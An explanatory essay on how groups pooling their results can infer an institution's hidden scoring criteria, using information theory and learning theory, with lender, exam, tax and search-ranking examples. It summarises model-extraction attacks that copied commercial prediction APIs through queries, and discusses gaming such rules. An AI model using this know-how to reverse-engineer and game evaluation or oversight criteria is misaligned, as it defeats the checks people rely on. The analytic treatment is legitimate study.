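# How pooling results across many measured parties speeds the inference of secret criteria

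## What is a secret criterion, and what does a measured party learn about it?

Many institutions judge people by standards they do not fully publish. Examination boards keep their questions secret until the day of the test. Banks do not tell applicants how they score loan applications, tax offices do not explain how they choose which returns to audit, and search engines rank websites by signals that website owners mostly have to guess. Institutions usually justify this secrecy by saying that people who knew the standard would aim at it directly and neglect what it is meant to measure. But each result depends on the standard, so every grade or refusal gives the person who receives it a small amount of information about that standard, and people can compare their results. Information theory and learning theory help answer how quickly a group can work out a hidden standard this way, as does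 the history of test takers, borrowers, gig workers and website owners who have tried it.

The measurer is whoever sets and applies the criterion. A measured party is a person, firm or AI system that the measurer judges and that sees some result. The secret criterion is the part of the measurement that the measurer hides. An observation is one measured party's known features together with the result that party received. Pooling means combining observations from several measured parties and analysing them together.

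What a measurer hides can be content, a rule or a cut-off, and the difference affects how much a single result gives away.

In an exam, the secret is usually the questions themselves. The scoring may be public, with one mark per right answer, but the test still stops working once candidates have seen the questions. *Item and Test Security*, a guide to computer-based testing, therefore treats restricted access to test items as the core of test security, even for low-stakes tests that reuse the same items over the years to track a trend. A candidate who remembers four questions after the exam knows part of the secret exactly.

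A loan applicant gets less direct information, seeing only the result of the lender's secret rule and not which features count or how much. Taxpayers learn even less. The US Internal Revenue Service uses a formula to score returns and decide which to examine. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, point out that the agency hides both the formula and the scores, whereas people can look up their own credit scores. Under the U.S. Code (2021), the government need not disclose its standards for selecting returns if the Secretary of the Treasury determines that disclosure would seriously impair enforcement.

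A cut-off is the score at which the result changes. Because it is a single number, people who know their own scores can narrow it down quickly by comparing results. If one applicant fails with 61 and another passes with 64, the cut-off is above 61 and no higher than 64. Sometimes the measurer publishes past cut-offs. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, give the example of centralised college admissions, where universities often do this and applicants use last year's cut-off to estimate this year's.

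### Why measurers hide things, and what counts as gaming

Competition is one reason for secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg recount how a group of car insurers kept their scoring models from a consumer organisation by claiming them as trade secrets. The reason that matters here is gaming, which means raising a measured result without improving the quality it stands for. Google's head of search, Elizabeth Reid, put the case about as strongly as anyone has in a court affidavit that Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) reproduces: "Fighting spam depends on obscurity." (Reid was arguing against an order to hand data to Google's competitors, so this is advocacy, though spammers plainly do exist.)

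The standard example of gaming comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), the paper that gave its name to the study of how people respond to automated decisions about them. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. A school could choose pupils by the number of books in their homes, and this would work until parents found out and bought books that nobody reads.

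People can also respond to a known criterion by improving. Someone who learns that lenders reward prompt repayment, and starts paying debts on time, has probably become a better borrower. Cofone and Strandburg call this kind of disclosure a tutorial in good financial behaviour. Opening several extra credit cards because the formula favours them is gaming, since it has no bearing on whether the loan gets repaid. Recent models include this distinction. In *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025), a user who does not deserve approval can either fake or improve, and the institution has to set one standard for everybody without knowing which type of user it faces.

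Cofone and Strandburg think measurers exaggerate the danger of gaming. Gaming works only if the criterion is a loose stand-in for what the measurer really cares about and the measured party can change the relevant features without too much expense or effort. A short applicant for a shelf-stacking job gains nothing from learning that the employer prefers tall people. They add that formulas with many interacting features are hard to understand, and that exploiting one may take coordinated changes to several features. Pooling results doesn't weaken the point about height, since applicants still can't change their height. The point about complexity seems weaker, because they picture an applicant working alone, and in a pool one competent analyst can work out the formula for everyone.

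The lifetime of a secret is the time from a criterion's first use until measured parties know enough to raise their results without improving what it is meant to measure. That lifetime can continue after the criterion is published, if nobody can act on it. It can also end well before anyone knows the whole rule, because a borrower who has found two features that are easy to fake may not need the other eighteen.

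### The objection that outcomes give the rule away

Hardt and colleagues dismiss secrecy in one sentence as "not a robust solution", because information about a classifier (the rule that sorts people into accepted and rejected) may leak, and because an outsider can often learn it from the classifier's outcomes. In their model, the measurer publishes the classifier, people change their features in response, and the measurer has to choose a rule that still works afterwards. They allow that the analysis may show secrecy to be necessary for some problems.

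The remark about outcomes doesn't specify, even roughly, how many outcomes an outsider needs to infer a lender's rule, or how long the lender can expect to keep the rule secret. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) quote the passage in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* and take it more literally. In their model, the firm keeps its classifier private, and each applicant estimates it from a sample of other people's features and results, such as those of friends. So when a rule is secret, people still respond to their best guess at it.

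### A lender with twenty features

Suppose a lender records twenty yes-or-no features of every applicant, such as whether they own a home or have held the same job for two years. The lender approves applicants who have more than half of the features on a list drawn from these twenty. Everybody knows this, but the contents of the list are secret. Each feature is either on the list or off it, so there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible rules, and at the start an outsider has no reason to prefer any of them.

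We can measure what the outsider doesn't know in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Each such answer halves the number of candidates. Halving 1,048,576 candidates twenty times leaves one, so the outsider lacks twenty bits.

The equal odds are a simplification that keeps the arithmetic easy and suits a lender who has revealed nothing about its criterion. Real applicants would think income a more likely criterion than the colour of the letterhead, so they would start with fewer than twenty bits missing. A model can also omit odds altogether. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), users know only a set of possible classifiers, and the firm chooses both how wide that set is and which member to use.

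Each applicant receives one answer, approved or refused. The answer has a 30% chance of differing from what the hidden rule alone would give, for example because a clerk mistypes a figure or a loan officer overrides the computer. This probability is called the noise rate. At a noise rate of 50%, the answers would be coin tosses, and nobody could learn anything about the rule from them, however many they collected.

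Suppose an applicant is refused once, and half of the possible rules would refuse someone with her features. If the lender never made mistakes, the refusal would eliminate the other half, leaving 524,288 rules and giving her exactly one bit of information. With noise, she cannot eliminate any rule, because the lender could have refused her by mistake under a rule that would approve her. Rules that would refuse her become 1.4 times as likely as before, and rules that would approve her become 0.6 times as likely. The chance that her best guess at the whole rule is right rises from about one in 1,050,000 to about one in 750,000. Applying repeatedly with the same features would average out the mistakes, but she would eventually learn only whether the rule approves or refuses her, which is the one bit she would have gained from a single decision without noise.

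She has no one to compare herself with. Suppose a thousand applicants pool their features and answers, that each feature is present in a random half of them, independently of the others, and that five of the twenty features count. An analyst splits the applicants by home ownership. If owning a home is one of the five, the 500 owners will have had about 213 refusals and the 500 others about 287. If it does not count, both groups will have had about 250, typically differing by sixteen or so through chance. A gap of about 75 is therefore hard to mistake for chance. The analyst then repeats the comparison for each of the other nineteen features.

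The pooled results still contain errors, and nobody in the pool knows whether their own answer was one of them. But the errors fall on owners and non-owners alike, while a feature that counts always shifts the results in the same direction. With only twenty applicants, the comparison wouldn't be reliable, because the expected gap is one or two refusals and luck alone produces about two. The example uses a thousand so that crude sorting is enough, but a more careful analyst can manage with fewer. The number of observations needed to infer a rule to a stated accuracy and confidence is called its sample complexity.

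The applicants in this example supply passive observations, which come from parties as they happen to be. A group could also make chosen observations by submitting inputs picked to be informative, such as two applications that are identical except for home ownership.

Ghalme and colleagues simulated something close to this with loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a classifier to approve or deny loans on six features that a borrower could plausibly change, including available credit and the number of credit inquiries. Each simulated applicant then saw a random sample of other people's features and results, used it to fit a simple estimate of the classifier, and changed their own features accordingly. With 128 results, some applicants moved towards approval and others moved in seemingly arbitrary directions. With 1,024, most moved towards approval, but many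 did not move far enough to be approved. The firm did not benefit either, because its predictions became less accurate when applicants acted on bad guesses. Ghalme and colleagues call this loss the price of opacity.

The simulation's counts do not apply to the twenty-feature lender. The simulation's results contained no errors, and applicants had to estimate how much each feature weighed, whereas in the lender example they need to learn only whether it counts. The applicants who stopped short in the simulation had learned the direction of the rule but still could not benefit from it, so the rule was still effectively secret from them.

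### Leaks and theft

A secret criterion can also become known without anyone inferring it, if an insider leaks it or an outsider steals it. A scoring rule is recorded in code and documents, and the staff who wrote it know it. The research organisation RAND makes this point about the algorithmic know-how of AI developers, which can leak through a conversation or a screen that a visitor happens to see. There is no obvious reason a lender's formula would be safer.

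Colombia shows how abruptly scores can change once a secret formula gets out. From 1994 its municipalities interviewed households and gave each family a poverty score between 0 and 100. Urban families at 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance. The threshold was fixed and known, but local officials did not have the formula behind the score until some time after July 1997. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined about 18 million individual records and found that once officials had the formula, a sharp drop appeared in the distribution of scores at exactly 47. Among families in the same municipality and month whose answers were nearly identical, a likely sign of fabrication, 97% had scores below 47 and 91% were interviewed after 1997. In most cases the recorded score matched what the formula gives for the recorded answers, so whoever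 cheated had mainly changed the answers. Separate household surveys, in which nobody had anything to gain, showed no such drop.

This was an official release to insiders, not strictly a leak, but it had the same effect. One disclosure was enough, regardless of how many families had compared their scores.

Theft also exposes secret information all at once, and it is part of what Google fears. Reid's affidavit describes spammers obtaining Google's spam scores through a breach at a competitor, then using them to identify and hack websites that Google trusts.

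People often combine leaks with inference, because a leak may be incomplete. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), an exhibit in the search monopoly case, contains notes on an earlier leak of Google documents. Those documents named components of the ranking system but did not give the curves and thresholds that turn them into a ranking. According to the notes, the documents alone are not enough to work out the system, "but the data likely does" supply the rest. The data are Google's logs of searches and clicks, which are far richer than anything a website owner sees. Google was resisting an order to share them, so the engineer had reason to stress how revealing they are.

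A partial leak can rule out most of the possible rules. If a former employee of the twenty-feature lender mentions that eight of the features have never counted, the number of possible rules drops from 1,048,576 to 4,096. The pooled refusals then have to supply only twelve of the original twenty bits.

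## How many observations does it take to infer a hidden rule?

If the lender with twenty features never made a mistake, each answer would give an outsider at most one bit, so nobody could be sure of the whole list from fewer than twenty answers. At a noise rate of 30%, each answer gives far less than one bit. Information theory gives a minimum number of answers for this case, below which even a perfect analyst will often be wrong, and learning theory gives a number that is always enough. The two can be far apart, and the number actually needed usually lies between them.

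### The fewest answers that could be enough

Recall that when half of the possible rules would refuse an applicant, her answer makes the rules that agree with it 1.4 times as likely as before and the others 0.6 times as likely. The true rule agrees with the answer 70% of the time and disagrees 30% of the time. In bits, which means taking logarithms to base 2, multiplying a probability by 1.4 is a gain of 0.485 and multiplying it by 0.6 is a loss of 0.737. So from each answer the true rule gains, on average,

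$$0.7 \times 0.485 - 0.3 \times 0.737 \approx 0.119 \text{ bits.}$$

The hidden rule starts with a probability of one in $2^{20}$, so an outsider needs 20 bits of evidence to become nearly certain of it. At 0.119 bits per answer, that takes at least about 168 answers.

For any noise rate $q$, the same calculation gives

$$I = 1 - H(q), \qquad H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

$H$ is the entropy, which measures the uncertainty about whether a given answer is a mistake. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) made entropy the basis of information theory. $H$ is zero if the lender never errs and one bit if half the answers are wrong, in which case they carry no information about the secret. Inferring a secret of $B$ bits takes at least $B/I$ observations.

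Even a small error rate removes a larger share of the information than the share of digits it corrupts. Shannon considers a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets 1% of them wrong. The line transmits 919 bits of information a second rather than 990, because the receiver doesn't know which ten digits are wrong, and identifying them would take another 81 bits a second.

An outsider who will settle for being right most of the time can stop a little before 168. The tool for this is Fano's inequality, which Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe as the oldest and arguably still the most versatile way to prove that a statistical task is impossible. If there are $M$ equally likely candidates and the data carry $J$ bits about which one is true, then anyone who picks a candidate will be wrong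 with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{J + 1}{\log_2 M}.$$

Analysis cannot add information that the data did not contain, and $n$ independent results carry at most $n$ times the information of one. A hundred of the lender's answers therefore carry at most 11.9 bits, and any analyst working from those answers alone will name the wrong list at least 36% of the time. Reducing that risk to 5% requires at least 152 answers. *Non-adaptive probabilistic group testing with noisy measurements* (2011) applies the same argument to a laboratory that tests items in batches to find a few defective ones among many, when some tests give the wrong result.

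These minimums assume that every answer is as informative as possible, which requires that the analyst could not have predicted it. Suppose instead that the lender approves 95% of applicants under every candidate rule. The analyst can then predict most answers, and at the same 30% noise rate each one carries at most 0.023 bits on average. The minimum for twenty bits rises from 168 observations to nearly 870. So a criterion that almost everybody passes, or almost everybody fails, takes many more observations to infer. By contrast, an analyst who can choose each question to split the remaining candidate rules evenly can come close to $B/I$, as *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021) proves for searches through an ordered list.

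### A number that is always enough

A group of applicants needs a guarantee, not just a minimum, to know when it can stop collecting observations. The simplest guarantee applies to a lender who makes no mistakes.

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduces the problem with a customs official who has to learn to recognise smugglers on sight. At first the official searches every traveller thoroughly and notes who was smuggling, then settles on a rule based on what was visible before the search, such as hairstyle or nervousness. The customs service might want to be 98% sure that this training period will produce a rule that is right for at least 80% of travellers. The error $\varepsilon$, here 0.2, is the share of cases that the rule may get wrong, and $\delta$, here 0.02, is the probability that an unrepresentative sample leads to a rule that does worse. Learning theorists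 call a rule that meets both conditions probably approximately correct, or PAC.

The method is to take any candidate rule that fits all the observations. To see how many observations make this safe, call a rule bad if it would misjudge more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of applicants:

1. A bad rule fits one randomly drawn observation with probability less than $1-\varepsilon$.
2. It fits $n$ independent observations with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$.
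3. The probability that at least one bad rule fits all $n$ is therefore less than the number of candidates times $e^{-\varepsilon n}$.

Setting that last quantity equal to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of candidate rules, $|\mathcal{H}|$ is its size, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. $\mathcal{H}$ is unrelated to the entropy $H(q)$. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), the standard textbook, gives the same result and proof.

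For the lender's $2^{20}$ candidates, with 5% error and a 5% risk of failure, the formula gives $(13.86 + 3.00)/0.05$, or about 337 observations. The noiseless minimum is only twenty because it assumes that each answer eliminates half of the remaining rules. The formula has to cover any mix of applicants, and also rules that are wrong about only one applicant in twenty and so survive most observations. If each feature is present in a random half of applicants, the 337 observations also identify the lender's exact list, with the same 5% risk of failure, because any wrong list misjudges at least 8.8% of applicants and so cannot be right for 95% of them.

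The number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so making a rule more complicated does little to protect it. Each further feature that might be on the list doubles the number of candidates but adds only about fourteen observations to the 337. With forty features there are about a trillion possible lists, and 615 observations are enough.

### What noise costs

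When the lender makes mistakes, the true list will usually fail to fit some of the observations, and possibly no list will fit them all. Angluin and Laird's remedy is to choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest observations. This works because random mistakes do not change the order of the candidates. A rule that misjudges a fraction $e$ of applicants will, on average, disagree with a fraction

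$$q + (1-2q)\,e$$

of the noisy answers. The true rule disagrees with 30% of them, and a rule that is wrong about 5% of applicants disagrees with 32%. Better rules still disagree less often, so an analyst can pick the best one without knowing how often the lender errs. The best rule's disagreement rate even provides an estimate of the noise.

But the analyst now has to tell 32% from 30%, instead of 5% from zero. Noise multiplies the gap between the rules by $1-2q$, which is 0.4 at a 30% noise rate. Chance variation in an average falls only with the square root of the number of observations, so detecting a gap 0.4 times as wide takes $1/0.4^2$, or 6.25, times as many. In general, noise multiplies the number of observations needed by roughly $1/(1-2q)^2$. The information bound scales similarly, because $1-H(q)$ is close to $0.72\,(1-2q)^2$ when the noise is heavy.

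| Noise rate $q$ | Most bits per answer, $1-H(q)$ | Fewest answers for a 20-bit secret (about) | $1/(1-2q)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.919 | 22 | 1.04 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 38 | 1.56 |
| 30% | 0.119 | 168 | 6.25 |
| 45% | 0.0072 | 2,770 | 100 |

Occasional errors do little to protect a hidden rule. A lender would have to get nearly half of its decisions wrong to keep its rule secret for much longer, and few lenders could afford that.

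The guaranteed number also rises, although by how much depends on the proof. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the full version of Angluin and Laird's theorem, in which

$$n = \frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-2q)^2}$$

observations are enough. For the lender this comes to about 88,000, which is far too pessimistic. The proof estimates every rule's disagreement rate separately, and so it pays for $\varepsilon$ squared. As Diochnos notes, Laird found a better bound that depends on $1/\varepsilon$ alone. One way to get there is to compare a bad rule with the true one only on the applicants about whom they differ, since everywhere else the lender's mistakes count equally against both. That argument gives

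$$n = \frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon\left(1 - 2\sqrt{q(1-q)}\right)},$$

or about 4,000 observations for the lender, twelve times the noiseless 337. (The factor is 12 instead of 6.25 because guarantees like this are accurate only up to a modest constant.) Even 4,000 is probably generous, since the proof treats every wrong list as if it were only just bad, and most of them misjudge far more than 5% of applicants. The thousand applicants in the earlier example, who were enough for crude sorting, fall between this figure and the minimum of 168.

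The analysis so far assumes that mistakes are random and independent. Diochnos also covers deliberate corruption. An adversary who can falsify some of the results, but not the applicants' features, makes the task no harder than random mistakes at the same rate would. An adversary who can invent whole observations is much more dangerous. If the fabricated share reaches $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, no method can guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ for every mix of applicants, however large the pool. For an error of 5%, that share is about 4.8%.

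### Weighted scores, exact and pass-or-fail

Real scoring rules usually give features different weights. A lender might start everyone at a base score, add points for each feature and approve applicants above a cut-off. The weights can be any numbers, so the set of candidate rules is infinite and $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ no longer helps. The number of observations the pool needs then depends heavily on whether applicants see their scores.

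Suppose they do, and there are two features. An applicant with neither scores 40, one with only the first scores 55, and one with only the second scores 48. The base is then 40, and the features are worth 15 and 8 points. With $d$ features there are $d+1$ unknowns, the $d$ weights and the base, and each exact score gives one linear equation in them. So $d+1$ observations are necessary, and they are sufficient if no equation follows from the others. If the homeowners in a pool are exactly the people who have held the same job for two years, the scores give only the combined value of those two features, however large the pool is.

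*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) tested this on commercial services that charge customers to query a prediction model. Many of these models are logistic regressions, which compute a weighted sum of the features and convert it into a probability with a fixed formula. An attacker who saw the probabilities could reverse the formula to recover the sum, and could reconstruct such models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies matched the originals on every tested input. At Google's prices at the time, this would have cost less than ten cents.

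The experimenters then withheld the probabilities and returned only the predicted class, like telling an applicant only "approved" or "refused". Copying the models now took about 2,050 queries on average, fifty times as many. A different method needed only 827 on average, but its copies agreed with the originals on just over 99% of inputs. The experimenters could also choose their inputs, and methods that searched near the boundary between the two classes did clearly better than random sampling. Applicants who don't choose their features would probably need more than 2,050 results to make a copy as good as the 2,050-query ones.

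The number of observations needed differs because some results carry more information than others. An approval or refusal carries at most one bit, while Amazon's service reported probabilities to sixteen significant digits.

For pass-or-fail results, learning theorists replace the number of rules with a measure of how flexible the set of rules is. Suppose a lender weighs ten features and has eleven applicants. One applicant has none of the features, and the other ten each have a different one. By adjusting the base score and the ten weights, the lender could produce any of the 2,048 possible patterns of approvals and refusals. An outsider who knew ten of the answers would therefore learn nothing from them about the eleventh. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest group for which a set of rules can produce every pattern. For weighted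 rules on $d$ features it is $d+1$, so here it is eleven.

A secret cut-off on a known score has a VC dimension of one. If someone with 61 passes, someone with 64 must pass too, so two applicants with different scores can never show all four pass/fail combinations. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that $\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon$ observations are enough to learn a cut-off, however many cut-offs are possible. That is 74 observations for a 5% error rate with a 5% risk of exceeding it.

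The same eleven applicants help explain why the number of results needed grows like $d/\varepsilon$. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves the lower limit with a construction of this kind. Suppose 80% of all applicants have none of the ten features, each of the ten one-feature types makes up 2%, and the lender is equally likely to approve or refuse each type. A result for one type reveals nothing about the others, so the pool needs results for most of them. After 34 results, half of the ten types will, on average, still be missing. Guesses about those types will be wrong half the time, which leaves an error of 5%. If the unusual types are half as common, missing half of them leaves an error of only 2.5%, but it takes twice as many results to get that far. The number of results also doubles if twenty types, rather than ten, share the original 20% of applicants.

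The matching upper limit took decades. Theorists had long known that a number of observations of order

$$\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

was necessary, but the general guarantees were larger by a logarithmic factor until Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed it. Hanneke's method takes a majority vote among many rules, each fitted to a different, overlapping part of the data. For weighted rules an ordinary tool is just as good. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, proved that the support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest observations on either side, also achieves the optimal order. This settled a question that Vapnik and Chervonenkis had raised in 1974.

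For ten features at 5% error and 5% risk, the expression comes to $(10+3)/0.05$, or about 260 observations, compared with eleven exact scores. This is only an order of magnitude, because the theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified. Random mistakes multiply the number by roughly the $1/(1-2q)^2$ from the previous section but do not change how it grows. *Near-Optimal Bounds for Learning Gaussian Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) shows that when features follow a bell curve, the number needed is still about $d/\varepsilon$, apart from logarithmic factors.

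### When these counts do not apply

The analyst may be searching among the wrong rules. Suppose the lender also looks at something the applicants can't see, such as how often their accounts were overdrawn. Then two people with identical known features can get different answers, and no list or set of weights fits. Learning theorists call this the agnostic case. The analyst can still look for the rule that best matches the lender's decisions, but the number of observations needed rises to the order of $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. For ten features at 5%, that is about 5,200 observations instead of 260. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements already achieves this order, so a cleverer method could improve only the constant.

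The larger sample also gives a weaker result. If the best weighted rule misjudges 12% of applicants, pooling can only be expected to produce a rule that misjudges up to 17%. That may be good enough for gaming, which does not require knowing the whole rule.

A set of candidate rules wide enough to be sure of containing the truth can explain any pattern of results, so it supports no prediction about the next one. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that if the set's VC dimension is infinite, no number of observations is enough to guarantee a good rule. In one of their examples, the rules differ only in the frequency of a wave and are still unlearnable in this sense. People pooling their results therefore have to start with some idea of what lenders look for, and any estimate of how many observations they need is only as reliable as that idea.

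The guarantees also cover only applicants like those in the pool. An error of 5% means that the inferred rule is wrong about 5% of the population from which the observations came, so a rule inferred from salaried homeowners may be badly wrong about self-employed tenants.

Many measurers rank people against each other, which breaks the assumption that each result depends only on one person's features and a fixed rule. If a lender has money for fifty loans a month, a score of 60 may pass in a quiet month and fail in a busy one. An analyst who mixes the months will see contradictions and mistake them for noise. Applicants in the same month all face the same cut-off, so a pool could still recover the weights by comparing them. But next month's cut-off depends on who applies then, and it will be higher if many members of the pool have raised their scores.

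Finally, the lender may change the rule while the pool is still collecting observations. Earlier observations then describe the old rule. If the twenty-feature lender drew up a completely new list after every hundred answers, the pool could never get more than 11.9 bits of information about the current list, and its best guess would be wrong at least 36% of the time. A small revision is much less disruptive. If the lender adds or removes a single feature, and the pool knows that nothing else has changed, it has only twenty possibilities to distinguish. That takes 4.3 bits, which requires at least about 36 answers.

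## How does a secret's lifetime shrink as more observers cooperate?

The time needed to infer a secret depends on how fast observers collect answers. At a 30% noise rate, nobody can reliably infer the twenty-feature lender's list from fewer than about 168 answers. Someone who applies for one loan a year would need about 168 years to collect that many, while 168 such people pooling their answers would need about one year.

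### A formula for the lifetime

Suppose $N$ parties pool their results, each party receives $r$ results per period, and each result carries at most $I$ bits about the secret. After $T$ periods the pool holds $NrT$ results. If the results are independent, together they carry at most $NrTI$ bits. A secret of $B$ bits therefore cannot fall to inference before

$$T = \frac{B}{N\,r\,I}.$$

For the lender, $B$ is 20 bits, $I$ is 0.119 bits and $r$ is one application a year.

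| Parties in the pool | Shortest possible lifetime (about) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 168 years |
| 10 | 17 years |
| 168 | 1 year |
| 2,000 | 1 month |
| 60,000 | 1 day |

The speed-up is linear, so a group of $N$ parties finishes $N$ times as fast as one party. Most of the time saved comes from the first few parties added. Going from one party to ten saves about 150 years, while going from 2,000 to 20,000 saves four weeks.

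These figures are lower bounds, and a real pool would take longer. Two thousand applicants would need six months to collect the 1,000 answers used for crude sorting, and two years to collect the 4,000 that the general guarantee required. A perfect analyst might uncover the secret in about a month, but an ordinary one should expect to take between a month and two years.

The figure for one party is even more optimistic, because it assumes that she can have a different and informative set of features each year. If her features stay the same, she can learn the list only by pooling results with others.

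The other quantities in the formula matter as much as $N$. 2,000 applicants would need at least a week if the lender erred in only 10% of cases, and at least seventeen months if it erred in 45%. A leak reduces $B$, and the one that ruled out eight features would cut the minimum for the same pool from a month to eighteen days. $B$ is also smaller if people can game the rule without knowing all of it. The formula assumes a fixed rule and independent results. If the lender changes its list before $T$, the applicants have to start over, and answers that share a cause, such as one careless clerk, carry less information than the same number of independent answers.

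Pools rarely start at full size, either. Suppose ten people join every month and each then reports one application a year. The total number of answers grows with the square of the time, because new members keep joining while existing members keep reporting. The pool reaches 168 answers after about twenty months. With twenty people joining each month, it would take about fourteen months, which is less than a third shorter. Old decision letters can shorten the wait much more. If 168 people each bring last year's decision to the first meeting, and the lender has not changed its rule since, the pool could have enough answers on its first day.

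### A cut-off, with and without a choice of tests

The speed-up is linear only if each extra party's result is as informative as the others'. Passive observations usually meet this condition. Parties that can choose what to test may do much better overall but gain much less from cooperating. A hidden cut-off is the simplest example.

Suppose a lender scores every applicant between 0 and 1, applicants know their scores, and the lender approves everyone above a secret cut-off without error. A pool of applicants wants to locate the cut-off to within 1/1024.

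If the observations are passive, the pool has $n$ applicants whose scores fall at random. The cut-off must lie between the highest refused score and the lowest approved one. Each of these is on average about $1/(n+1)$ away from it, so the expected gap between them is about

$$\frac{2}{n+1}.$$

The gap shrinks to an average of 1/1024 after 2,047 observations, though a pool would need about 4,900 to be 95% sure of a gap that small. The applicants can collect the results in any order, and nobody has to know anybody else's result before applying, so the work divides evenly. One party would need all 2,047 results, while 31 parties would need about 66 each.

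Now suppose that parties can test any score they like, perhaps by submitting made-up applications. One party can test 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer. Each further test halves the remaining range, so ten tests reduce it to 1/1024 of its original size. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the general rates for reaching an error of $\varepsilon$, which are on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ observations for a passive learner and only $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for a learner who chooses what to test.

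Thirty-one parties can test 1/32, 2/32, ..., 31/32 at the same time. The answers leave one interval of width 1/32. In the next round, the parties divide that interval into 32 parts in the same way, which gives $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ parts. They finish in two rounds, while one party needs ten, so 31 parties are only five times as fast as one.

The gain is small because the simultaneous answers overlap. If the lender refuses a score of 0.5, it would also refuse 0.4 and 0.3, so testing those scores adds no information. Thirty-one answers about a cut-off can form only 32 different patterns, so they carry at most five bits, compared with up to 31 bits for unrelated answers. With $p$ parties testing at once, each round can shrink the range by a factor of at most $p+1$, so the group is about $\log_2(p+1)$ times as fast as one party. The same logarithmic speed-up applies to searching sorted tables.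 Räcke's *Lower Bounds* states that searching $n$ entries with $p$ comparisons at a time takes at least order $\log n/\log(p+1)$ steps, and Snir's *On Parallel Searching* (1985) showed that $p$ processors can achieve order $\log n/\log p$.

Snir's result requires that all the processors can read the same memory cell at once. If they cannot, the number of steps is at least of order $\log n - \log p$, so extra processors help much less. Similarly, a pool of people gains more from cooperating if everyone can look up the last round's answers on a shared page than if they have to pass the answers from person to person.

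Brânzei, Paparas and Recker (2020), in *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds*, work out the total cost of hurrying. A search among $n$ ordered positions that has to finish in $k$ rounds takes a number of comparisons of order $k\,n^{1/k}$. For the cut-off, the options look like this:

| Rounds | Parties testing at once | Tests in all | Speed-up over one party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
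| 5 | 3 | 15 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 5 |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 10 |

In the last column, cooperation adds little because a single tester is already so fast. Ten of her results reveal as much about the cut-off as 2,000 passive ones. Applicants' isolation from each other protects a cut-off from passive observers, but hardly at all from someone who can submit whatever she likes.

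### Mistakes make extra testers more useful

At a 30% noise rate, a lone tester can no longer halve the range with every answer. To make her chance of error negligible in a long search, she needs an expected number of tests close to the minimum $B/I$, according to *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022). For a ten-bit cut-off, that minimum is 84 tests. She would probably need more in practice, because the formula in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) has extra terms that become negligible only in much longer searches. With ten bits and a 5% risk of error, those terms are within a constant factor of the main one.

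If all 31 parties tested the same midpoint and went with the majority, they would be right about 99% of the time. After ten rounds, the pool would have the right answer with a probability of about 91%. By Fano's inequality, a lone tester who accepted the same risk would need at least 68 tests. The pool is now nearly seven times as fast, compared with five times when the lender made no mistakes, even though this is an inefficient way to use 31 parties. Repeating a test is useful here because correct answers can outvote wrong ones, whereas it would add nothing if every answer were right.

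The gain becomes fully linear if the parties can ask less restricted questions. Tsiligkaridis, Sadler and Hero (2013), in *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization*, study a group of players who give unreliable yes-or-no answers about where a target lies. Each question may concern any region, including one made of separate pieces. If the players' errors are independent, the largest average reduction in uncertainty from a round of questions is the sum of the largest reductions each player could provide alone. Asking all the players at once achieves the same reduction as asking them in turn, even though only questions asked in turn can build on earlier answers from that round.

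If nobody makes mistakes, ten parties can learn ten bits in one round by each reporting a different binary digit of the target's position. Cut-off tests need 1,023 parties to get the same result, because asking whether the cut-off is above a given score can reveal the first digit but not the others.

Lenders who reveal exact scores are vulnerable in a similar way. It takes 21 applications to work out a weighted score on twenty features, and they can all be submitted at once. 21 parties can therefore do it in one round, while a lone applicant needs 21 rounds.

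### How often does the pool have to talk?

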